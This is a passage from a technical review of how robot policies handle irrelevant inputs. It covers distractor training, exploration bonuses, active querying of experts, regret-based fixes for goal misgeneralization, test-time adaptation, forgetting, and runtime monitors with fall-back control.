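| World model | 74 ± 3% |
| World model, with distractors | 78 ± 2% |
| World model, with new instructions | 81 ± 1% |
| World model, with five more tasks | 81 ± 4% |

The four-point difference between training with and without distractors could easily be chance. New instructions and additional tasks raised success at least as much, so any benefit from distractors may come from variety in general.

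The world model is also a learned network that can fail on unfamiliar images. Sharma and colleagues note that it can't handle starting images too different from its training data, and inserting objects makes images less like that data. A policy could learn to exploit the resulting errors, so tests on a real robot matter. The researchers' tests on a real robot used the policy trained without distractors. It put an eggplant into a sink in 72% of trials, compared with 4% after imitation alone and 32% after training in a conventional simulator. For closing a drawer, training in the conventional simulator worked better, with 74% success against 62%. These results show that training in generated videos can transfer to a real robot, but not whether adding distractors helps there.

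### The noisy television

Irrelevant variation can also defeat exploration. Many exploration methods add a novelty bonus to the reward, such as

R(s, a) + β · N(s, a)^(−1/2)

where N(s, a) again counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s. The agent can only count what it observes, and irrelevant inputs make familiar situations look new.

For example, suppose a robot can stand in 100 ordinary places, or in front of a television that shows one of a million pictures at random at each step. To keep the example simple, let N count observations alone, including the current one. After 10,000 steps spread evenly over the ordinary places, N is 100 in each, and the bonus there has fallen to 0.1β. In front of the television, almost every picture is new, so the bonus is still about β. The robot would have to watch for about 100 million steps before that bonus fell to 0.1β. Unless the task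 offers a larger reward elsewhere, the robot will stay in front of the television. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. If the television is visible from everywhere, every place keeps looking new, so the bonus doesn't favor any place over another.

Rewarding surprise instead of novelty has the same weakness. If the bonus is the robot's error in predicting the next image, random pictures on the television keep producing errors however long the robot watches. One fix is to compute the bonus only from features that the robot's actions influence, which excludes the television. But the robot can also influence features that are irrelevant to its task. If it finds the remote control, it can change the pictures itself, and they count toward the bonus again.

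A more general repair is to reward only the uncertainty that more data would remove. Jiang and colleagues do this in a method called EDE. They train several models, each of which predicts a range of possible returns for an action, in the form of quantiles. Let θᵢⱼ be the j-th quantile according to model i. Then

reducible uncertainty = average over j of Varᵢ(θᵢⱼ)

irreducible uncertainty = Varⱼ(average over i of θᵢⱼ)

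Suppose one action returns 0 or 1 on a coin toss, and two models have both learned the quantiles 0 and 1. The reducible part of the uncertainty is 0 and the irreducible part is 0.25. For another, rarely tried action, one model predicts quantiles of 0.2 and 0.4, and the other predicts 0.6 and 0.8. The reducible part is 0.04 and the irreducible part is 0.01. A bonus for total uncertainty would steer the agent towards the coin-toss action, while a bonus for only the reducible part would steer it towards the rarely tried one.

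On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of the method it builds on. Two methods that used total uncertainty to guide exploration did worse than a standard baseline with no exploration bonus. This supports the distinction, although EDE differs from these methods in other ways.

The television is still a problem for this repair if its pictures are unfamiliar to the models. The models' predictions may differ from one another on each new picture, as they may on any off-distribution input, and the agent then receives a bonus for looking. The bonus disappears only once the models have learned that the pictures don't affect the return. So exploration may work poorly until the agent has learned some of the invariance that exploration was supposed to teach. Watching the television does vary u, but the robot stands still while it watches, so it learns to ignore the pictures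 in only one position.

### Exploring on real machines

Sharma and colleagues write that trial and error on a real robot takes operator time, causes wear and raises safety concerns, and that failures are frequent early in learning. The Procgen agents each trained for 25 million steps. At ten actions per second, a robot would need about 29 days of continuous operation to take that many.

A maximum-entropy policy can learn where randomness is dangerous. In a navigation test by Eysenbach and Levine, it moved predictably past heavily penalized regions and more randomly in open space, whereas noise added to an ordinary policy drove it into those regions. But a policy that learns the penalties by trial and error has to enter such regions first, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be next to a person.

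### Variety or quantity in robot data

Developers who train robots by imitation face a similar choice between recording more demonstrations in the same room and moving to a new one. The most extensive evidence comes from Lin and colleagues (2025), who collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), they found that the variety of environments and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair (400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations for 8, 16 and 32 pairs). Policies trained in 32 environments succeeded in about 90% of trials with new objects in new places.

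*HubEgo-100K* also describes an experiment by Black and colleagues (2025) that held the amount of data fixed and varied the number of locations from 3 to 104. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with more locations. With 104 locations, the model performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) reports a conflicting result for policies trained in simulation. With 50,000 demonstrations in total, increasing the number of environments had little effect. With 5,000 environments, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 did help. These findings may be compatible with the earlier ones, because 50,000 demonstrations across 5,000 environments is only ten per environment, well below the 50 at which Lin and colleagues' policies stopped improving. Each simulated environment also contained several rooms, so even the sets with fewer environments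 showed many backgrounds. *EgoVerse* (2026), which uses recordings of people, did find that more scenes reduced prediction errors in new scenes, most clearly in one of its two tasks when data were scarce.

*Physical AI* (2026), a review, calls the advantage of variety the most consistent finding in this area, but cautions that controlled studies are rare. The experiments with many homes can't show how much of the gain comes from learning to ignore irrelevant inputs such as wallpaper, because a new home also changes the height of the table and the shape of the cups.

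Some kinds of variety can also hurt. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) varied the shape of the demonstrated movements in simulation and on a real arm. When the demonstrations all followed nearly the same path, the policy could not recover if a test started somewhere else. But when demonstrations showed very different movements for the same situation, the correct action became ambiguous, and with larger datasets, more consistent demonstrations worked better. New backgrounds do not cause this harm as long as they vary independently of the task, unlike the camera viewpoints that Xing and colleagues tied to particular tasks.

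## Can the learner choose the data that exposes the fault?

In active learning, the learner chooses its next data so that effort goes where the policy is weak, and not, for example, into an hour of demonstrations in a kitchen the robot can already handle. The learner scores each candidate situation, picks the highest-scoring one, obtains data or an expert's answer there, retrains, and repeats. The candidates can be simulator settings, moments when a robot might ask for help, or questions about what the user wants. Irrelevant inputs can distort some of the most common scores.

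### Novelty, disagreement and the poster

Suppose the gripper's target can move, and let g be its distance from the usual place. The correct action is −0.5(x − g). In training the target never moved, so g was always 0. The gripper also receives 10,000 background inputs. The learner can query an expert about one of two situations. In the first, a new poster changes every background input by +1 or −1. In the second, the poster is familiar, but the target has moved 3 units.

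A novelty score measures the distance to the nearest training observation. If the poster never varied in training, that distance is √10,000 = 100 for the new poster and 3 for the moved target, so the learner asks about the poster. Asking about one poster does not lower the score of the next, because two random posters of this kind differ by 2 in about half of their inputs, which puts them about 141 apart. The thousandth poster therefore scores as high as the second, and a learner with 100 questions and a steady supply of new posters would never ask about the target.

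A disagreement score instead compares the actions of several policies that started from different random weights. Let each policy be

a = −0.5x + vg + w·u,

where the right values are v = 0.5 and w = 0. As before, the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01. The table shows the typical spread of the policies' actions.

| Training | New poster | Moved target |
|---|---|---|
| Constant poster | 1 | 0.03 |
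| Varied posters | 0 | 0.03 |
| Constant poster, weight decay | 0 | 0 |

Training with varied posters has pushed w to zero, so all the policies ignore the new poster. They still differ slightly in v, so the learner asks the expert about the moved target. The expert answers that the action at x = 0 should be 1.5, and this one answer is enough to set v to 0.5.

If the poster stayed constant in training, choosing questions by disagreement also favours questions about new posters. These questions have some use, because the policies would miss the target in front of a new poster. But each answer corrects w in only one of 10,000 directions. A designer who knows that posters don't matter can vary them in training without consulting an expert.

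In the last row, weight decay has removed v along with w, so no policy responds to the moved target and all of them miss it by three units. This is the worrying case because the policies agree perfectly, so no disagreement prompts the learner to request data that would expose the error.

Adding more policies to an ensemble helps only if some of them lack the shared bias. If each policy independently learns a false cue with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them learn it is 0.59 for an ensemble of five and 0.12 for an ensemble of twenty. If each learns it with probability 0.99, the figure for twenty is 0.82. Policies that learn from the same data by the same method are unlikely to err independently, so the true probabilities are probably higher. There is little direct experimental evidence. In a CoinRun experiment that Plaut describes, an ensemble was no better than random at deciding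 when to ask for help. He suspects that the moved coin was too subtle a change for such methods. A shared bias could also produce this result, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Choosing the training environment

In a simulator, the learner can measure a policy's failures directly, even when every policy shares them. Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019), in *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*, built an early system that did this for simulated robots under varying torso mass and ground friction. They started from EPOpt, which in each round runs the policy under 240 random settings, trains on the 10% of runs with the lowest returns, and discards the other 216.

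The EffAcTS method first uses a few runs to learn how the return depends on the setting. It fits a fourth-degree polynomial to these runs, with a bandit algorithm choosing settings where the predicted return is low or uncertain. It then draws many settings at random, predicts the return for each, and runs the simulator only for those with the lowest predictions. With 24 runs for the fit and 24 for training, a round takes 48 runs instead of 240.

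On Hopper and on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, EffAcTS used 75% to 87.5% fewer runs than EPOpt and mostly matched its published results. With the fewest runs, the Hopper policy was unstable for one range of torso masses. The fit was usually good. The best run it selected should have been at the 10th percentile of returns, and its median position was between the 12th and 15th percentiles, but in one case it was at the 98th.

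Mass and friction are relevant to the task, and the search covered at most two such settings. The polynomial has 5 terms for one setting and 15 for two, but would have about 4 × 10¹⁴ for 10,000 background inputs. To search over posters this way, a designer would first have to describe each one with a few numbers, such as brightness and hue.

A low return is also an imperfect sign of a fault. Suppose the arm succeeds in 15% of trials in a nearly dark room, where no policy could exceed 20%. In front of a green poster it succeeds in 40%, where the best policy would reach 95%. A search for low returns picks the dark room, although there is little to learn there. Regret corrects for this by comparing the policy with the best one for the same environment θ:

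regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of J(π′; θ) − J(π; θ)

The regret is 5 percentage points in the dark room and 55 in front of the poster. If the arm ignored posters, they would not raise its regret, and the search would spend no time on them.

### Regret and false goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to find situations in which a proxy goal and the true goal call for different behavior. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A mouse that always heads for that corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is somewhere else. An adversary that picks mazes for high regret will therefore keep choosing ones with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

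They prove two results for finite problems with returns between 0 and 1. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes, and training produces a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may always go to the corner. Its failures, like those of the arm that throws the cup only in front of a green poster, are too rare to lower the average return much.

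Suppose instead that training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret. The policy observes which maze it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every maze and under any mixture of mazes after deployment. This holds only for mazes the adversary can choose, and it requires the true reward to be available in them.

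Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In the second, the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, and in the third it was collecting more keys than the mouse needed to open chests. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. One stores mazes with high estimated regret and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored mazes.

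With domain randomisation, the mouse learned the true goal only if about 10% of training mazes separated that goal from the proxy, or about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000, but only when a program that solved each maze gave it the exact regret.

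Nobody has such a program for most robot tasks. The practical alternative is to treat the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a maze as the best possible return. In the world with keys and chests, agents rarely achieved high returns by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimated regret there was too low, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Using measured returns therefore does not fully remove the problem of shared bias, because an agent that has never succeeded in a situation gets little indication that success was possible.

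The search must also be able to reach mazes that expose the fault. In the main experiments, edits never changed whether a maze separated the cheese from the corner. In a further experiment, ACCEL succeeded even when none of the original training mazes separated them, as long as its edits could. These agents moved on a grid, so the results are only indirect evidence about continuous control.

### Searching for weak conditions before deployment

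The same search can test a finished policy. If a policy fails under one condition in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The searches that produced the adversarial humanoids and Go programs described earlier were far more efficient than random testing, because the attackers used each game to learn where the victim was weak.

A designer can test every value when only one factor varies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and tested trained agents with the cheese in 122 different positions. Their maps show where each agent fails, which an average would hide. Agents trained with the more advanced methods handled more of the positions. But ten factors with ten values each have 10¹⁰ combinations, so for most robots the designer needs a score to choose which combinations to test.

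In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that robot policies handle poorly at particular stages of a task. They built 11 simulated manipulation tasks and, after training, changed an object's position, pose or identity. In a drawer task, a moved handle affects the opening, an unfamiliar object pose affects the grasp, and a moved target affects the placement. A designer who knows which stage is weak knows which part of the movement needs new demonstrations. However, the researchers chose the changes themselves, and every change was relevant to the task. Their tests measure how well new data repair a known weakness, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

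### Choosing when to ask an expert

In ordinary imitation learning, the demonstrations cover only situations that an expert gets into. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", adds the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far.

This can expose the false cue from the earlier example, in which the learner copied half of its last action instead of reacting to its position. Suppose the gripper starts at x = 8 and its first action is −3.6 instead of −4. Under the false rule, its movements add up to −7.2, and it stops at x = 0.8. The learner's error has led it to a position where the two rules differ, because the expert's answer there is −0.4 and the false rule gives 0.

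*Physical AI* points out that DAgger's error bounds depend on how well a policy can fit the expert's answers in the visited states, and do not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data. Asking the expert about every state is also a lot of work. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, add that people are likely to give worse answers when they are not fully in control of the machine, because the controls seem to lag. In their version, a person takes over when the policy performs badly. This method did better than DAgger and ordinary imitation in simulated and real driving, but the person has to watch all the time.

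Other variants let the robot decide when to ask for help. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), SafeDAgger uses a learned predictor of safety and EnsembleDAgger uses the uncertainty of an ensemble. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) combines novelty with an estimate of risk and limits how often the robot asks. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate progress on the task. If the policy ignores a new poster, the poster doesn't slow the arm down, so the progress estimate should not trigger a request unless the poster confuses the model that produces it.

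No score is best on every task. After three rounds on a simulated picking task, policies reached 40% success with Reward-DAgger and 25% with ThriftyDAgger. On a putting task, ThriftyDAgger did slightly better, with 50% against Reward-DAgger's 45%.

The robot can also learn more from each question it asks. In *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, 2025), the robot presents its plan and its uncertainty when it asks the teacher for help. If the teacher finds the plan valid, the plan becomes a demonstration, so the teacher has less to demonstrate.

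A robot can also ask for help too early. In the drawer task with an unfamiliar object pose, Zhao and colleagues handed control to an expert at six fixed times and trained a policy on each set of recordings, all with the same number of expert actions. The policy succeeded in 42% of trials when the expert had taken over immediately and in 78% when the takeover came at step 80. Early handovers use many of the expert actions on opening the drawer, which the policy can already do. A gate that reacts to the novelty of the image is prone to this mistake, because the image may look unfamiliar long before the robot needs help.

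Zhao and colleagues therefore measure novelty deeper in the network, in the features that pass from the vision-language part of the policy to the part that generates actions. They find the main directions in which these features vary across the original demonstrations, and the robot asks for help when too much of the current feature vector lies outside them. The threshold adapts after each handover, so that the robot asks earlier if the expert first had to undo its last movement and later if the policy would have done the same as the expert.

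This method produced the policy with the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. A program stood in for the human expert in these comparisons. None of the tests changed only an irrelevant input, so we don't know how many questions a new poster would trigger.

### What a mentor can guarantee

The theory behind asking for help matters most when a mistake can be permanent. If one of two untried doors leads to permanent disaster, a learner that has to try both will eventually open that door. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies how a learner can avoid such disasters with help from a mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to reward. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the learner's, when both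 start in the same state.

The learner keeps a list of the states in which it asked the mentor for help, along with the mentor's action in each. At each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action. If the list contains a state within distance ε of the current one where the mentor took that action, the learner takes it too. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random moments to train the proposing algorithm.

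The main assumption is local generalisation. If the learner is in state s and uses the action that the mentor would take in s′, the resulting change in the probability of avoiding disaster is at most

L · ‖s − s′‖.

Each unchecked mistake therefore costs at most Lε. A smaller ε makes mistakes cheaper, but the learner then has to ask in more places to cover the state space, up to a multiple of ε⁻ⁿ if states have n dimensions. Plaut and colleagues balance the two by setting ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Apart from constants and a logarithm, the regret and the number of questions both grow at most as fast as

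T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the learner asks a question both shrink to zero. The learner eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor and rarely asks questions.

The proof also assumes finitely many actions, a fully observed state, exact distances, and a known and sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. Even then, the bound on the share of steps on which the learner asks a question can fall extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, it reaches 10% after 10^(2n+2) steps, which is 10,000 steps for n = 1 but 10²⁶ for an arm with six joint angles and six speeds. Each irrelevant input that counts towards the distance multiplies the number of steps by 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect that starting with existing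 data, which most robots have, could improve the bounds considerably.

The mentor's action in front of a blue poster is equally good in front of a green one, so the assumption holds. But if the distance includes the poster's pixels, the learner asks the mentor anyway. Plaut and colleagues reply that the state can be any suitable encoding of the situation, as long as the learner can measure how far a new state is from earlier ones. An encoding that omits the poster would solve the problem, but someone has to know that the poster can be left out.

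The choice of encoding also matters when a small change is relevant. In their medical example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as an ordinary number makes two very different cases look alike, and the learner may not ask when it should.

### Choosing questions about the reward

An expert's action shows what to do in one situation, but not which features of that situation matter. To find that out, the learner can ask about the reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward function for a program that buys flights. She penalises price and stopovers, and the program correctly picks a $7 non-stop flight. Alice also dislikes overnight flights but left this out of the reward function. She didn't notice because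 the program's first choice had never been an overnight flight, but it buys one when given a different set of flights.

Their method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice reveals what she thinks of overnight flights. The method selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

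H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is the entropy in bits. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be the true one. If Alice would give the same answer under both, the gain is 0. If she would give opposite answers, it is 1 bit. If she would pick either answer with equal probability under both, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is again 0, so the method doesn't waste questions on choices where she has no preference.

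Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Well-chosen questions led to clearly better decisions in new environments than random questions or a single choice from the full set of reward functions. But the answers came from a simulated user whose errors followed exactly the model the method assumed, and real users may be less predictable.

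These questions can show that a feature is irrelevant, which the training data alone often cannot, but only if the feature occurs in the training environment. The coffee robot's counter has never held a vase, so no question about behaviour there can reveal the right weight on broken vases. Mindermann and colleagues suggest also actively choosing the environments. For the coffee robot, that would require a simulator that can put a vase on the counter.

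## Does learning after deployment help?

A policy can keep learning after the arm is installed in the kitchen. It then trains on the backgrounds it actually encounters, such as a wall with a new poster, so the designer does not have to predict them. But a kitchen does not provide rewards the way a simulator does, and further training can make the policy worse at what it already does well.

### Learning without a reward

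*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) defines the usual setting, test-time adaptation. The robot receives a stream of observations without rewards or labels. An update rule may change the network's weights, the observation, or both, using only what is available at that moment.

The robot still has a record of its own actions, which is enough to construct prediction problems with known answers. Training on such problems is called self-supervised learning. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020), Hansen and colleagues split a policy into an encoder f, which turns images into features, and a head that turns features into actions. A second head h uses the same encoder to predict which action led from one image to the next:

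L = ‖aₜ − h(f(oₜ), f(oₜ₊₁))‖²

During training, the network learns from both the reward and L. After deployment the reward is gone, but the robot can still compute L. It acts, records the next image, updates f and h with a gradient step on L, and chooses its next action with the updated encoder. The action head stays fixed. The method assumes that features that make the prediction accurate again will also suit the action head.

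Hansen and colleagues report better generalisation in 31 of 36 test environments, which included new colours and videos playing behind simulated bodies. The adapted policies also remained stable in episodes ten times the usual length. But the prediction task has to suit the problem. In a first-person maze, the agent did worse after adapting by predicting actions, but better after adapting by predicting how far an image had been rotated.

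The gripper shows what kind of background this method can correct. Let the encoder compute z = x + v·u, let the policy choose a = −0.5z, and let the second head predict the action as z′ − z. In training u was always 0, so the prediction was exact. With a new background, it is wrong by

v·(u′ − u).

If a video plays in the background, u changes at every step, and gradient steps on the squared error shrink v in each direction the video varies. If a new poster hangs still, u′ = u, so the error is zero even though the gripper misses its target. Deep encoders are not linear, so a still background can disturb their predictions too, which is presumably why the method also helped with new colours.

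Later systems apply the idea to vision-language-action models. In *Juno* (2026), a robot arm makes 40 attempts under a new condition, updates its policy offline, and is then tested with the weights frozen. Its success rate rose from 40% to 65% with noisy images and from 55% to 70% under changing light. The same procedure raised success from 68.5% to 72.7% in a simulator where nothing had changed, so some of the gain on the real arm may come from extra practice.

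*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts only a "latent prompt", a small set of learned numbers that the network receives along with the image and the instruction. Adapting one prompt to four simulated tasks together lowered average success from 64.1% to 63.3%, while adapting a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1%. The full method, which combines several prompts according to the situation, beat its baseline by 3.2 percentage points on one simulated robot, but on another the benefit depended on the task.

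### Learning from results and corrections

A reward would reveal the error caused by the still poster, because the gripper receives a lower reward when it settles in the wrong place. But learning from that reward, like learning from an expert's answer about a single poster, corrects the background weights in only one of 10,000 directions, so the next new poster will cause almost as large an error as the first.

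Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗₀.₆*, trained a vision-language-action model from rewards on real robots. People labeled each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot lost one point for every step and many more for a failed attempt, so a second network could learn to predict how far the robot was from finishing. An action that improved on this prediction by more than a set threshold was labeled "positive". The policy trained on all the data with these labels as an additional input, and after deployment it always received the label "positive".

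The method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry. In a test of removing one specific fault, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is evidence that practice can repair a known fault, but because a shirt's position is relevant to folding it, the test doesn't show that practice makes a policy ignore irrelevant surroundings.

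The method also needs people to label outcomes, reset the scene and sometimes take over the controls. Amin and colleagues treat every human correction as a good action. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots with dexterous hands, instead treats corrections as data of mixed quality, because the person and the robot are often misaligned at the moment of takeover. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives frequent rewards from the environment while the robot is working. This removes the need for human labels, but the accuracy of the derived reward then limits how good the policy can become.

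### Forgetting old skills

When a network trains on new data alone, it often loses what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π₀.₅ on five real-robot tasks in sequence, with 500 demonstrations of each. The table gives the scores after training on the last task, out of 100 and with credit for partial completion. Replay means mixing stored demonstrations of earlier tasks into the training.

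| Task | Trained on this task only | In sequence | In sequence, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Second | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Third | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fourth | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Fifth | 85 | 85 | 95 |

Storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average, but training also has to reuse them often enough. When only 5% of training batches came from the stored demonstrations, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points.

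The resistance to forgetting reported in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) depends on replay, which mixes old data into the new training. In simulation, with 2% of the old data, pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points on earlier tasks, while smaller networks trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. Without replay, two pretrained models lost 70 and 75 points on one group of tasks. A few steps of further training restored the lost skills, so the networks had evidently kept much of the underlying knowledge.

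Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, avoided forgetting without replay. They trained a pretrained model on one simulated task after another by reinforcement learning, and used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices, so their product can change W₀ only in a limited number of directions. Forgetting averaged 0.3 percentage points. It rose to 40.9 points without LoRA and to 78.7 when demonstrations replaced reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the 78.7-point result to the fact that demonstrations can train the policy on actions it would almost never have chosen, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of actions it already tries and so changes it gradually. Forgetting also stayed very low when each task had its own lighting, the variation in these experiments closest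 to an irrelevant change.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations without replay caused about as much forgetting in simulation (70 to 79 points) as on Zhu and colleagues' real arm (81 points), though the measures differ somewhat. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because their tasks are too similar and may overlap with the pretraining data, but the training method seems to explain more of the disagreement than the simulator does. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning with LoRA prevents forgetting as well on real robots as it does in simulation.

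### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. They changed the floor's friction every two million steps, so the ant had to relearn its gait each time. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses this test, with friction coefficients drawn from between 0.02 and 2.

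Even with constant friction, performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. A robot that takes ten actions per second would reach 20 million steps in 23 days.

Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. In networks of this kind, an inactive unit passes on no gradient, so its weights stop changing, much like the weights on a background that never varies. Dohare and colleagues therefore reset a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random weights throughout training. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, this largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same loss of adaptability in grid worlds and video games. Several remedies from other settings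 failed there, and some did worse than no remedy. "Regenerative" methods helped consistently.

These networks were small and started from random weights, and the ant's friction is relevant to walking. A large pretrained model that needs only a short update may never train long enough to lose plasticity. Amin and colleagues also restart each round of training from the pretrained weights and use all the data collected so far, mainly to keep the policy from drifting. This should also limit the loss of plasticity, but it means repeating earlier training.

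### Lasting and passing changes

Adaptation can only start after the input has changed, so it doesn't help with the first few actions. Suppose the policy updates at every step, and each update removes 2% of the remaining error caused by a new background. After 10 steps, 82% of the original error remains, and after 200 steps, less than 2%. An arm that has moved to a new room will soon work normally, though it may drop the cup before then. It may also drop the cup when a person in a bright coat walks past the camera for one second, because it receives about ten unfamiliar images and the coat is gone before the policy has adapted.

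Robots in a fleet can learn from each other's early failures. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes robots that pool their experience to improve one shared policy and then receive the improved version. If a poster causes one robot to fail, the others could have a policy that handles it before they encounter it, but they would also receive any mistakes in the shared policy.

One such mistake is a new false cue. Suppose the gripper moves to a dim room where its camera image shows x only with random errors, while a bright monitor displays x exactly. Let the encoder be

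z = p(x + noise) + vu,

where u is the number on the monitor. At first p = 1 and v = 0. The self-supervised error is smallest at p = 0 and v = 1, since the monitor predicts the gripper's movements perfectly, so adaptation shifts all the weight to the monitor. This may well improve the policy while the monitor works. If the monitor then freezes at some value c, the policy chooses a = −0.5c at every step, and the gripper moves away in a straight line without ever stopping. Before the update, the frozen monitor would have made no difference.

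A task reward would also reinforce reliance on the monitor, for the same reason. The remedies are the same as before deployment, such as data in which the monitor doesn't match the gripper, but a deployed robot collects whatever data its surroundings happen to provide.

### Updating a policy that has passed its tests

Developers of safety-critical systems commonly freeze a policy after validating it, because the test results apply only to the policy they tested. Detecting a failure rate of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 trials. At one minute each, these take 50 hours on one robot, so a robot that learns overnight would need more than two days of testing after every night. A policy that updates at every step differs from the tested version after its first action.

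One response is to update less often. Amin and colleagues update in batches. They collect robot data with a fixed policy, train a new version offline, and then replace the old one. They chose this for convenience, but it also leaves time to test each version and keeps a working one to return to.

Ji and colleagues automate a similar check while the robot is working. They apply each update to a copy of the prompt while the old prompt stays in control, then use both to predict features of the next camera images. The new prompt takes over only if its predictions are better for the most relevant parts of the image, no worse for the image as a whole, and better in most of the individual comparisons. This filters out updates that fit only a single moment. However, the arm never acts on the new prompt before it is adopted, and the check measures prediction rather than success at the task, so the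 encoder that relies on the monitor would pass.

Regression tests check directly for lost skills by repeating a fixed set of old tasks after each update. They would have caught the drop from 100 to 20 in the table, but smaller losses are harder to detect. With 100 trials before and 100 after an update, a true drop in success rate from 95% to 90% is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. A fixed set of tests also won't reveal that a policy has learned to rely on a false cue unless it includes a test in which that cue is misleading.

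Validation results apply only to the conditions tested, so freezing the policy does not keep them valid either once the arm moves to a room unlike any in the tests. Its failure rate there is unknown, whether or not its weights have changed. The operator can keep using the tested policy or let it learn from the new room, which would make it a less tested policy.

Irrelevant changes make this choice easier in one respect. If only the poster is new, the right action in every old situation hasn't changed, so an update shouldn't change what the policy does there. A developer can run the old and new versions on thousands of stored observations, without a robot, and reject any update that alters the actions by more than a small amount. This comparison takes little enough computation to repeat after every update. It can't replace trials on the robot, because small differences in action can grow over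 an episode and the recordings contain only situations that the old policy or its demonstrators reached.

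## Can a policy notice unfamiliar input and fall back?

For situations that no test covered, designers can add a second system that monitors the policy while it runs. This system has to detect when the policy is likely to choose a wrong action, even if it can't determine the right one, and then hand control to something safer, such as a person or a routine that stops the arm.

### The parts of the system

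A monitor computes a score mₜ at every step from the observation, the policy's internal features or its recent actions. When the score reaches a threshold τ, a fall-back policy π_f takes over:

aₜ = π(oₜ) if mₜ < τ, otherwise aₜ = π_f(oₜ)

The designer also has to decide when the ordinary policy gets control back. Under this rule, it resumes as soon as the score drops below τ, so a score that hovers around τ could make the arm start and stop several times a second. Setting a lower threshold for resuming than for stopping prevents this. A stricter rule leaves the fall-back in control until the end of the episode, but then any false alarm prevents the ordinary policy from finishing the episode.

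If the score is an estimate of the probability p that the policy will fail, the costs determine the threshold. Suppose that stopping always prevents the failure. It is then worthwhile when

p > (cost of stopping) / (cost of failing).

If a stop wastes one minute and a broken cup takes 20 minutes to clean up, the arm should stop whenever the probability that continuing will break a cup exceeds 5%. But most monitors produce a distance or a measure of disagreement instead of a probability, so designers usually set the threshold by how many false alarms they can accept.

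### How false alarms add up

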